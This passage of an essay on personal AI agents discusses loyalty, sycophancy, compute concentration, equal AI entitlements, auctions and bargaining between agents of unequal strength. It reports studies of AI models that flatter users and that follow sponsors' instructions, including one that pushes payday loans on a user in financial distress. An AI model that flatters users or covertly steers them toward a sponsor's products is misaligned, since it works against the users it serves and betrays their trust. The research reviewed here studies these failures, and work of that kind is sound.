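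Flattery is harder to judge, because many people like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the forum had voted that the writer was. On average, eleven AI models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of these cases. The researchers also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI or a franker one. Those who talked to the flattering AI became more certain that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

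If people return to the agent that flatters them, high adoption may be a sign of the problem Zuckerberg says it would rule out. Whether it is depends on what he means by a person's goals. A man who wants to hear that he was right gets what he wants from such an agent, but it has failed him if he also wants to stay on good terms with his brother. Outsiders should be careful about deciding which goal is the real one. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users valued its validation and used it as a kind of therapy.

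Zuckerberg's case is stronger if it rests on scrutiny rather than adoption. Not everyone has to catch a disloyal agent, because those who do can warn the others. Among the readers whom the AI openly tried to persuade, 22% noticed some bias, and they were right about 80% of the time when they named the books. With a billion users, that would be many people able to give a warning. Users can also share defences. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test with ten models that anyone can download. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%.

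But people have to know to ask, and a table doesn't help if the agent buys something without showing it to them. Maier and colleagues also tested a case where they expect neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites to help. They told the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, and then posed as a user in financial distress. The ten models promoted such a loan in 958 of 1,000 trials.

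Testers could check an agent's loyalty directly by giving it purchases for which they know the best option, changing the commission, and seeing whether its choices change too. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* similarly counts an agent as successful only if it reaches the right outcome without breaching its duties of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The benchmark also records how often agents reach a deal, but does not treat that rate as a measure of whether they met these duties. The number of people who use an agent does not measure this either. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) recommends that independent reviewers examine how companies train and evaluate their assistants, because users cannot reliably tell whose interests an answer serves.

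### Krier's nested limits

Even a loyal agent should not do everything its user asks, and somebody has to decide which requests it refuses. Zuckerberg complains that a leading model would not help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school, on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. He defines alignment as sharing a person's goals and values, not the company's, but adds that there are legal and safety boundaries.

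Krier compares such boundaries to Matryoshka dolls, which fit inside one another. The law is the outermost doll, the company that supplies the agent is the next, and the user is at the centre. If the tenant asks her agent to get the rent down, the law forbids the agent to forge her payslips, regardless of what she or the company wants. The company may add its own rules, such as a ban on threatening anybody. Within these limits, the tenant decides whether the agent bargains hard or politely, and whether it mentions that she has a baby.

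The middle doll, the company's own rules, is the controversial one. Krier would let a company refuse topics just because it thinks they are bad for its brand, since dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that an agent falls short of the loyalty the law requires of a human agent if its developer's own idea of harmlessness deprives the user of a benefit. On this view, an agent should be loyal to its user except where that would break the law, which leaves the company little room for its own rules.

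The stricter view goes too far if it treats every refusal as a betrayal. If a company openly refuses to help a tenant, she knows to look elsewhere, which she wouldn't know if it secretly took a commission from the landlord. Doctors, similarly, may decline to perform an operation, but they may not recommend one because somebody is paying them to. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) explains that the law imposes such duties on doctors because patients lack the expertise to protect themselves, and the threat of penalties gives them some protection. A similar law for agents would let companies limit what their agents do, but not secretly turn them against their users. The law would then require loyalty, whereas Krier expects it to come mostly from competition.

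### Dependence on the supplier

A supplier can change or end the service as well as refuse requests, as with a token allowance. Muse runs in Meta's cloud on a virtual machine, a part of a larger computer that behaves like a separate one, and the person's data is stored there too. Someone whose agent has handled her email for five years, and has learned how she writes and whom she avoids, would lose a good deal if it disappeared. Other companies can also limit what an agent can do. Amazon has blocked Muse from its site, NDTV Profit reports, so even if Muse acted only in its user's interest, it could not buy her the cheapest kettle if Amazon were selling it.

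Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, argues in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that this dependence defeats Zuckerberg's purpose. She says that companies can dominate people as effectively by controlling compute as by controlling secret models. Four companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, and Meta is trying to catch up. Zuckerberg himself writes that compute will always be finite. As long as a handful of companies decide how to allocate it, every personal agent will depend on them, however widely the agents are distributed. In her view, Zuckerberg worries about government tyranny but ignores private power, and his only remedy for it is to trust Meta.

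Supporters of personal agents can reply that Zuckerberg promises a fully private mode. NDTV Profit describes a future version of Muse that would encrypt everything with a key that only the user holds. This would stop Meta from reading a user's secrets, but Meta could still change the model or close the service. Encryption might even make an agent's disloyalty harder to discover, since outside investigators could examine only the conversations that users chose to hand over.

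Publishing the models is a stronger reply. A model consists of *weights*, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's permission. On the day Zuckerberg's essay appeared, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller relative of the model behind Muse. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for personal assistants that run on the user's own machine. Its 30 billion weights take up about 15 gigabytes at four bits each, so a good personal computer can hold them. The licence is an ordinary open-source one, which the software developer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, prefers to the "janky" terms of Meta's earlier Llama models.

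Someone who runs Glimmer at home has a copy that Meta cannot withdraw or change. She also writes its instructions, so no company can add a line about favoured airlines. This control matters because the ten models that Maier and colleagues tested all had published weights and still followed a sponsor's suggestions. Publishing a model's weights lets the user decide who instructs it, but does not make the model put the user's interests first.

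For now, few people can take advantage of this. The Los Angeles Times article *Zuckerberg lays out Meta's new vision for AI* (2026) describes the people who can download and modify Glimmer as "well-versed techies", and says Zuckerberg hopes they will build easier products for everyone else. The best models also stay in the data centre. Meta has released an open version of Muse Spark too, but it is keeping Muse Wonder closed. Glimmer therefore addresses Goodman's point for everyday tasks like sorting email, which don't need a data centre, but not for a tenant facing a landlord who can rent one.

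Krier relies on competition. He expects people to identify "parasitic" agents quickly and abandon them if switching is very easy. But the experiments on steering give reason to doubt that users would notice so quickly, and switching may not stay easy. Krier thinks AI is less prone than social media to network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it and therefore harder to leave. Meta, however, is planning to create such effects. Infobae's *Meta ve en Muse el impulsor de la superinteligencia personal* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg wants billions of Muses to work together in one large network, and a person who left Meta might lose her place in it. Rivals were also scarce in October 2026. The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* reports that OpenAI offered its agent, Dots, only to high-paying users and that Apple's and Google's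 agents lacked many of Muse's abilities.

Goodman would regulate the data centres instead. She draws on the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who argued in the 1980s that people's freedom to publish electronically might depend on legal regulation of the underlying networks. Telephone companies own the wires but must carry everybody's calls, and she suggests similar duties for companies that rent out compute. A cloud company under such a duty could not refuse to run a lawful agent because it competed with the company's own. She would also require builders of large data centres to set aside "civic compute credits" for non-profits, local governments and schools, as cable companies once had to reserve channels for the public. Companies would have to disclose how much compute they control, what they charge and who gets it, including how much they keep for themselves. Outsiders could then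 check whether Meta was keeping Zuckerberg's promise to devote the "significant majority" of its compute to people's individual goals.

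## Equal rights to use the same models

A *use entitlement* is a right to a set amount of use of a given model, such as a daily allowance of tokens or a year's subscription. Holders can use the same model as everyone else without having to own chips or trust an agent with their affairs.

Two people have fully equal entitlements if they can use the same model, in the same quantity, at the same speed and with the same permissions. A company could give both a million tokens a month but put one on a weaker model. It could give them the same model but make one wait at busy times, which hardly matters for translating a letter but ruins a live conversation. Or it could let only one of them use the model to look for flaws in software. Companies already charge for advantages in model, quantity and speed. TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving everyone in this country free access to ChatGPT Plus* describes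 ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's first paid tier, as offering more advanced models, greater capacity and faster image creation for $20 a month.

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that formal access to AI does not guarantee effective use, and that access to a model is not the same as access to a working agent. An equal entitlement to an agent would therefore also have to cover the software that lets the model open a calendar or pay a bill.

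### Why a free tier is not an equal share

A free tier guarantees everyone a minimum amount of use but doesn't limit how much anyone can buy.

Suppose a company gives a hundred people 10,000 free tokens a day each, and ten of them buy another million each. The company supplies 11 million tokens a day, so an equal share would be 110,000. The ninety who pay nothing get one-eleventh of that. The next year, the company doubles the free allowance to 20,000, and the ten buyers increase their purchases to 5 million each. The total is now 52 million, and an equal share would be 520,000. The ninety get twice as many tokens as before, but only one twenty-sixth of an equal share.

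Whether they should mind depends on what they want the tokens for. Someone who uses AI to plan meals is better off than last year, and the ten buyers' money may have paid for the improvement. But if she is competing with one of the ten for a contract, she may be worse off. A minimum also requires only a willing supplier, whereas an equal share requires a ceiling, so somebody has to stop the ten from buying more or divide up all the capacity so that none is left to sell.

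Most people have only basic access to AI. In South Korea, about 23 million people have used generative AI, and 21 million of them use free, lower-tier models, according to science ministry figures in The Korea Times' *Korean firms to unveil AI service developed under gov't project* (2026).

### National schemes in Malta and South Korea

Malta's scheme is closer to an equal entitlement. Under an agreement with OpenAI, every resident and citizen can get a year of ChatGPT Plus after finishing a free AI course created by the University of Malta, Quartz (2026) reports. The first phase began in May 2026. The scheme gives everyone who qualifies the same minimum access, but anyone can still pay for a more expensive plan.

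By early November, about 50,000 people had applied for the course and 32,000 had finished it, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. So fewer than 6% of Malta's roughly 575,000 people had met the condition. Some of the others were presumably still taking the course, were too young, or didn't want the subscription. The government has refused to publish the contract because it contains commercially sensitive information, though the minister offered to show it in confidence to the opposition member who had asked. Maltese voters therefore cannot check what their government has promised in return, or what happens when the year ends.

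South Korea's scheme is larger and relies on Korean companies. Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, said that AI should be a basic right rather than a luxury (Bahk, 2026, *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*). Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, are to give all citizens free AI agents without usage limits (The Korea Times, 2026, *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle*). In early December 2026 they were still testing the services, which were due to launch on 15 December.

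The promise of access "without usage limits" depends on most people using very little. The government is providing the three groups with computing power equal to 512 Nvidia B200 chips. If the groups reach their target of 5 million monthly users, each user will have about nine seconds of chip time per day. The 2,000 or so chips that the government plans to pay for would raise this to 35 seconds. The companies may add chips of their own, and one chip can serve many people at the same time. But if all users start running agents for hours, the companies will have to slow the service down, switch to a smaller model or introduce limits.

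The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that the services had reached at least 90% of the performance of paid foreign ones, according to Pressian's *'외국 AI 90% 성능, 공짜로 쓴다'…"12월 15일 '모두의 AI' 정식 서비스*. He did not say how this was measured, and he admitted that the services still lagged slightly in reasoning. He said the main benefit would be that people could handle taxes, residence certificates and other official business in one place.

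At the same meeting, President Lee Jae-myung said he was against making the service free. He thinks people respect something more when they can see its price, and he suggested giving people coupons and letting the companies compete for them. Coupons would also make entitlements easier to compare, because everyone could receive the same value, whereas a heavy user of a free, unlimited service may get a hundred times as much as a light one. But equal coupons would still be only a minimum unless the government barred people from adding their own money.

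### Functions that only some people may use

Companies withhold some functions even from customers who would pay for them. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 but kept the full cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.1 to the public but reserves Claude Mythos 5.1 for selected users. A model that helps a hospital find and repair flaws in its software would also help a criminal break in.

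Equal use conflicts with safety when a model has a function that hospitals could use for good and criminals could use for harm. If everyone must have the same permissions, a society has to either give the function to everyone, including criminals, or withhold it even from hospitals. Letting only trustworthy people use it avoids both results but gives up equality, and somebody has to decide whom to trust.

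In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg argues against restrictions because the world has many small systems that no leading security firm will examine, and their owners can protect them only if they have capable tools. But he also accepts some unequal access. He wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that its engineers can repair critical systems early, and he expects defenders to sometimes have more advanced models than everyone else. His disagreement with the other companies is therefore partly about how long the inequality should last and how many people should have the advantage. A head start of a few months for defenders is easier to reconcile with equal rights than a permanent division.

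Krier generally prefers bargaining to regulation, but he makes an exception for catastrophic risks. He would have the state ban some uses of AI outright, because someone who intends to release a pathogen is not a person to bargain with. A ban that applies to everyone treats people equally, but it doesn't settle who may use functions that are both dangerous and useful.

For those, a licence may be the best available compromise. Anyone who passes a driving test can get a driving licence, so people have an equal opportunity to get one even though not everyone has one. With a similar licence for AI, a technician at a small hospital could qualify for the full cybersecurity functions by passing a test and a background check, without OpenAI having to select her. Licences do favour people with the time and schooling to pass. Even Malta's introductory course may have put some people off, and a serious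 test of competence would exclude many more. But published requirements would at least let people who fail appeal against the decision.

### Dworkin's auction

Another difficulty with giving everyone the same subscription is that people want different things. In a 1981 article on equality of resources, Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island who agree to divide what they find there equally. He proposed judging the result by an *envy test*, which a division fails if anyone would prefer somebody else's bundle of goods to their own.

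Identical bundles always pass the envy test, since nobody can prefer another's bundle, but Dworkin thought this was not enough. In his example, the person in charge trades everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret and gives everyone the same amount of each. A man who hates eggs and claret has a fair complaint, because a different choice of goods would have suited him better. A Maltese illustrator who would rather have had an image generator than ChatGPT Plus could make the same complaint.

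Dworkin's solution is an auction. Everyone receives the same number of clamshells, which are useless except for bidding. The auctioneer proposes a price for each item and changes the prices until demand matches supply. People may then change their bids or ask for the goods in different lots, and the auction continues until everyone is satisfied with what they have bought at those prices.

Suppose a mathematician and a shopkeeper have 100 clamshells each, and 10 hours of a strong AI model and 100 hours of a basic one are for sale. The mathematician works on hard proofs, so a strong hour is worth 20 basic ones to her. The shopkeeper mostly answers customers' questions, so a strong hour is worth only 5 basic ones to him. If the auctioneer starts by asking 5 clamshells for any hour, both want to spend everything on strong hours, 20 each, but there are only 10. He therefore raises the price of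 strong hours and lowers the price of basic ones. At 10 clamshells for a strong hour and 1 for a basic hour, the mathematician spends all her clamshells on the 10 strong hours, and the shopkeeper spends all his on the 100 basic ones.

| | Value to the mathematician, in basic hours | Value to the shopkeeper, in basic hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 strong and 50 basic hours each | 150 | 75 |
| What each buys at the auction | 200 | 100 |
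| What the other buys at the auction | 100 | 50 |

Both do better than they would with identical bundles. Neither would swap, because they had the same number of clamshells and faced the same prices, so each could have bought the other's bundle and chose not to.

### Bidding with unequal money

Zuckerberg says that his planned "dynamic auction mechanism" for extra compute will guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and direct the capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but people will bid with their own money.

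Suppose the mathematician in the example has $100 to spend and the shopkeeper has $500. The prices now settle at $20 for a strong hour and $4 for a basic one. The mathematician can afford only 5 strong hours, while the shopkeeper buys the other 5 and all 100 basic hours. She would gladly swap, because he has as many strong hours as she does and all the basic ones. He gets more because he has more money, not because her work has become less valuable to her or strong hours matter more to him.

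An auction of this kind gives capacity to whoever will pay the most for it. Those are the people who value it most only if a dollar means about as much to one bidder as to another. One advantage of the auction is that prices fall when few people want the capacity, so a student can run a long job cheaply at night. Another is that nobody at Meta has to judge whether a proof deserves more compute than a shop. People who can't bid at all still have Meta's free version. But Meta decides how to split capacity between the free version and the auction, and that decision may matter more to most people than the auction's rules.

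*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests giving each user the same initial amount of a virtual currency. The user's agent could spend it on shared resources such as computing power, private datasets and priority slots for urgent tasks. In one example, two people's agents try to book the same holiday accommodation. One agent gives way in return for a payment in the virtual currency, which it can then spend on something that matters more to its own user. The organisers could issue new credits from time to time so that people could change their priorities.

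Tomašev and colleagues have another reason for wanting a separate currency. Agents may trade far faster than people can follow, and a crash among them would do less damage to the ordinary economy if they weren't trading in ordinary money. A barrier between the two currencies would also protect equality. If the shopkeeper could turn dollars into agent currency whenever he liked, the equal starting budgets would soon matter little, and the auction would work much like Meta's. *Virtual Agent Economies* leaves open regulated exchange between the currencies, so the equality of the bidding would depend largely on how strictly a government limited that exchange.

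Equal budgets also don't make bidders equally skilful. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more effectively or get more out of what they buy. In the example, a clumsy agent might spend half of the shopkeeper's clamshells on strong hours he hardly needs. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions early evidence that weaker agents predictably lose in negotiations, and describes a proposal to use credentials so that agents deal only with others of similar ability. That might work for the sale of a bicycle, but it would not help in a common auction, where everyone competes for the same capacity. Giving every bidder the same model would help more, so an equal auction may depend on equal entitlements.

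Finally, the auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them. Tomašev and colleagues say these people would need an additional mechanism but don't specify one. One possibility is to reserve a standard bundle for anyone who doesn't bid, as a pension scheme has a default fund for members who don't choose one.

### Krier's vouchers and credits

Krier offers two ways to give people a fair start without organising everything as an auction. One is for a government to issue *agent vouchers*, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, which let parents choose a school at public expense. People could use agent vouchers for legal representation, democratic deliberation or help with essential government services, and competing companies would supply the agents. He would make the vouchers generous for decisions about health care or education but would not subsidise disputes over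 garage parking or lawn ornaments.

Somebody has to decide which needs go on that list, and Krier recognizes that a central body doing so would be engaged in the kind of planning he wants to avoid. For someone who can't get to work without a parking space, the garage may be essential. His alternative is a base allocation of compute credits that people spend as they please, which is close to universal basic compute. He thinks a combination might be best, with a general allocation for everyone and extra support for the legal and democratic functions in which a constitution guarantees equal participation.

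Swedish schools that take vouchers may not charge parents extra fees, so rich parents cannot top up the voucher to buy a place at a more expensive school. Krier proposes no such rule for agents. His vouchers would guarantee a minimum, and a wealthy litigant could add as much as he liked. A ban on topping up could make sense for some purposes, such as preparing a submission to a public consultation, where a government might want every citizen to have equal help. It would be hard to enforce, because a wealthy citizen could write the submission with a better agent at home and then submit it through the voucher agent.

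Krier expects the problem to shrink as agents become cheap, and he notes that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. Phones suit his argument because beyond a certain price there is no better phone to buy. With AI, a rich person can have a hundred agents work on the same question for a week and keep the best answer. Falling prices let both rich and poor people do more.

### Who counts as a person

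Equal shares require a list of recipients, and if someone appears on it twice, everyone else gets less. Suppose 100 people share 100 hours of AI time a day, and one of them invents 20 others. Each of the 120 claimants now gets 50 minutes, so the cheat collects 21 shares, or 17.5 hours, and everyone else loses 10 minutes. Fake accounts on a free tier mainly cost the company money, but when people share a fixed total, they take time from other users. AI also makes this fraud easier by making it easier to produce convincing faces, voices and documents.

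Malta deals with this by requiring an official eID account, which works where nearly everyone has one and trusts the state with the records. A *personhood credential* is meant to do the same with less surveillance. It is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has not already received one. An issuer, such as a government office, checks the applicant once. Her phone then creates a secret number and gives the issuer only a scrambled version to register.

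When she signs up for an AI service, her phone uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that she holds one of the registered secrets, but not which one. The phone also combines her secret with the service's name to make a code. The code is always the same at that service, so she can't open a second account there. It is different at another service, so the two companies can't use it to match their records.

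The method still has privacy risks. To stop people from getting a second credential under another name, the issuer has to compare applicants by something they can't easily change, such as a national identity number, a fingerprint or an iris scan. If an iris scan is stolen, its owner can't replace it as she could a password. If there are several issuers, they have to share some of this information, or someone could get a credential from each. A credential also hides only the holder's name, so if she asks the AI about her tax return and her daughter's asthma, the company may soon work out who she is. South Korea's services would probably know who their users are anyway, because they are meant to handle people's official business. According to The Korea Times, worries about identity verification, personal data and accountability have already led Korean service providers to restrict AI agents.

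A credential also cannot prevent a real person from lending it to somebody else. A man who pays 20 neighbours to use their credentials gets 21 shares, as he would if he had invented 20 people, although in this case the neighbours are paid.

Children are people too, but not all of them can direct a share. If the scheme excludes them, a couple with four children gets two shares for the needs of six people. If parents direct their children's shares, the same couple controls six, three times as many as a childless couple. It might be fairest to let children take over their shares gradually, with parents directing the rest. But then children could not have the same permissions as adults unless every adult accepted an AI suitable for a ten-year-old.

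Borders exclude far more people. Malta's scheme includes citizens who live abroad as well as residents, Quartz reports. Bae said that any Korean national could use South Korea's, which leaves it unclear whether foreign residents can. Such schemes can make people within a country more equal while widening the gap between them and people in countries that offer nothing. At the American price of $240 a year, ChatGPT Plus for everyone on Earth would cost about $2 trillion annually. OpenAI would surely accept less for such a large order, but no government represents everyone on Earth, and the taxpayers who could fund it mostly live in countries that can afford to buy subscriptions just for their own people.

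## Whether an equal share gives equal impact

An equal vote gives people equal impact because the rules count every ballot once. No similar rule applies to shares of AI, and a person's impact depends on what they achieve with their share. The claim that equal shares would give people equal impact therefore needs a further argument, roughly that people with equal shares of AI are equally capable, and that equally capable people can make an equal difference to the world.

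Few supporters say outright that an equal share gives equal impact. In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg predicts only that better tools will make each person more capable of shaping the future. Tomašev and colleagues come closer when they write that equal amounts of agent currency would give people's agents equal purchasing and negotiating power, although they worry that some agents will bid better than others. But if equal shares lead to very unequal impact, they may be worth much less than they sound.

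### The same AI in different hands

In his 1979 Stanford lecture *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that people can do different things with the same goods because they differ in their health, their size, the climate they live in and other ways. Someone who can't walk, for example, may need extra equipment just to get around. Sen therefore wanted to compare people's *capabilities*, meaning what they can actually do with what they have.

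Token allowances have the same problem. Models generally break a sentence in Burmese into more tokens than the same sentence in English, so a Burmese speaker's 10,000 tokens run out sooner. A blind person may have to use part of their allowance on descriptions of pictures that other people can see. Even two people with the same language and eyesight may think of different things to ask.

A 2023 trial in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), measured how much such differences can matter. The researchers recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook advertisements and gave a random half of them free, unlimited use of an AI adviser over WhatsApp. The adviser ran on GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide. Earlier research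 had found that people rarely read such guides, but because everyone had received some help, the researchers could be more confident that the first group did not report better figures simply out of politeness.

They followed the owners' revenues and profits for two months. On average, the AI made no detectable difference. But when they split the owners by how well their businesses had done before the trial, the weaker half did nearly 10% worse with the AI than without it, while the stronger half did about 15% better. The evidence is firmer for the loss than for the gain, which could conceivably be due to chance. The difference between the two halves is less likely to be due to chance.

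If a struggling shop makes $100 a month and a successful one makes $300, these effects would lower the first to $90 and raise the second to $345. The gap would grow from $200 to $255, even though both owners have the same adviser and can use it as much as they like.

In the 2024 draft, the researchers thought the difference arose because the weaker owners had asked for help with harder tasks. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, concludes that neither the questions nor the AI's answers explain the difference, which seems to come from the advice that owners chose to follow. A summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* says the weaker owners lacked the judgment to filter out generic or misleading suggestions. That is plausible, but some of them may also have lacked the money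 to carry out the better suggestions.

The trial is poor evidence about who gains most from AI today. GPT-4 is several generations old, and MIT Sloan Management Review reports that 80% of the owners had never used ChatGPT or anything like it. A newer model would presumably give less bad advice, and practice would help people recognise the bad advice that remained. But the trial still shows that equal access doesn't always lead to equal results.

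Other studies have found that AI helps the least skilled people most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers who started using an AI assistant at different times. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in speed and quality, while the best workers became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. An earlier version of the study put the gain for novices at 34% and suggested that the AI was passing on the methods of the most able workers.

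In a more recent randomised experiment, AI also narrowed a gap, this time between people with more and less education (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026, *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*). The better-educated still did better with AI, and they kept their advantage in a follow-up exercise without it. AI made up for part of what the less educated lacked, but they had not acquired the skills themselves. People without those skills depend more heavily on keeping their share of AI.

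The difference between the call centre and the Kenyan shops is probably due in large part to the kind of work. In a call centre, the customer supplies the problem, and the worker can often pass on the AI's suggestion unchanged. A shopkeeper has to decide which problem to work on, judge whether the advice suits her shop, and then find the time and money to act on it. Otis and colleagues similarly write that an owner cannot simply copy and paste business advice.

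A person with an equal share of AI is more like the shopkeeper, because nobody tells him what to do with it. That freedom is the main attraction of dividing AI, and it also leaves the most room for differences in judgment to show. If he instead works for a company that has already decided what the AI is for, he may gain as much as anyone, but somebody else directs its use.

Better agents might remove some of this problem, since a good one could reject the bad suggestions and carry out the rest, but its user would still have to tell it what to aim for. Imas, Lee and Misra tested how much a user's instructions matter in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). They asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota. If the agents failed to agree, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal gave them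 $4,000 to divide. Everyone wrote instructions for both the buyer's and the seller's agent, with the same goal of getting as much of the $4,000 as possible, and could rehearse as often as they liked.

When agents haggled for people, the results were at least as spread out as when people haggled for themselves, which suggests that the agents did not even out people's abilities. The agents had no information about the people who wrote their instructions, yet those people's personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in results. The rest came from other things, including randomness in what a model writes. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency", and think it may become a new source of inequality. Swapping in better models made little difference, so progress in AI may not remove this inequality by itself.

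### Haggling with unequal agents

Even if everyone were equally good at using AI, people who can get more or better AI could still have more impact than others. This matters most in positional contests, such as a lawsuit between two AI lawyers or haggling over a price, where every dollar the buyer saves comes from the seller.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both agents had the retail price. The buyer's agent also had its user's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the product's wholesale cost. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, for up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

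The researchers then compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more. Sellers with a weaker agent received 7% to 14% less, or about 9.5% on average. These are percentages of the price, so a seller's profit can fall by a much larger percentage. A trader who buys a car for $16,000 and would normally sell it for $20,000 loses $1,900 of his $4,000 profit if the sale price is 9.5% lower.

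Weak agents also made mistakes that a user would notice. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that can run on a personal computer, agreed to spend more than its user's budget about 12% of the time, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Zhu and colleagues found that the overspending happened mainly to buyers with low budgets. But agents with generous budgets tended to accept the seller's price too readily, so richer users in the simulation often got smaller discounts.

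These results came from a simulation with simple instructions and models that newer ones have since replaced. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) followed up with more advanced models in standard bargaining games. It reports that exploitation continued and was linked to reasoning biases that persisted even as the models became more capable.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal AI agents with real goods. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would like to sell and buy, and the company gave each of them $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised and haggled on the office's messaging system without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods, such as snowboards and ping-pong balls, in person.

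These deals came from a market in which every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. The company also ran three other markets at the same time, only for study. One used only Opus, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. In these mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid about $2.45 less when buying, which is about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

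Anthropic also asked people to rate the fairness of their deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance.

People with a weaker agent may not know that they are losing, in which case they are unlikely to demand a better one. Or the loss may be too small to care about, since someone who wanted a lamp may not mind paying $22 instead of $20. The experiment can't settle which explanation is right, because it was small and the participants were volunteers trading with their own colleagues. Part of the price gap may also have come from Opus being better at picking which deals to pursue.

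Anthropic's results seem to conflict with those of Imas and colleagues about what makes an agent successful. Among the Anthropic employees, the choice of model mattered, while instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect once the company adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. In the Toyota experiment, instructions mattered and the model hardly did. The difference may come from how people gave instructions. The car traders wrote out a strategy and practised with it, while the Anthropic employees gave their instructions in an interview of less than ten minutes. Aggression is also only one of many ways instructions can differ. If both results hold, giving everyone the same model would remove one source of unequal bargains, but differences in instructions would remain.

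### Buying nine extra units

If everyone had the same model, some people could still run more agents than others. *Agentic Inequality* treats the quality of a person's agents and the number they can run as separate sources of advantage.

Suppose two firms compete for a contract, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, as in the tenant's lawsuit. Each has a free share of 1 unit of AI, and one firm buys 9 more. That firm now has 10 of the 11 units, so it wins 91% of the time. If the free share were 10 units each, the same purchase would give it 19 of 29 units, and it would win 66% of the time.

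| Free share of each firm | Extra units one firm buys | That firm's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9 | 66% |
| 100 | 9 | 52% |
| 10 | 90 | 91% |

A larger free share therefore protects the poorer firm, as long as the richer one does not increase its purchases too. The richer firm's chance of winning depends only on how much it buys relative to the free share. In the last row, each firm gets 10 free units and the richer one buys 90 more. It wins 91% of the time, as it did when the free share was 1 unit and it bought 9.

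Falling prices do not by themselves make contests fairer. If the price of AI falls to a tenth, a government can give everyone 10 units for what 1 unit used to cost, but the richer firm can also buy 90 units for the old price of 9. Both firms can then do ten times as much work, and their chances stay the same. To improve the poorer firm's chances, the free share has to grow faster than the richer firm's purchases, which means either spending more public money on it or limiting what people can buy.

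The formula is an assumption, and in real contests an advantage may matter more or less than it implies. Economists often allow for this by raising each side's strength to some power. If the chances depend on the squares of 19 and 10, the richer firm wins 78% of the time instead of 66%. If they depend on the square roots, it wins 58%. Extra computing often brings smaller and smaller improvements, which would make the lower figure more realistic. But an exam that admits only the best candidate, or a race to file a patent, may be closer to the higher one.

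Small disadvantages could also add up over many deals. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to bargain far more often than people do, and compare this to high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. A household that overpays by 2% on $30,000 of purchases a year loses $600, although it may not notice the loss on any single purchase.

### A share of how much

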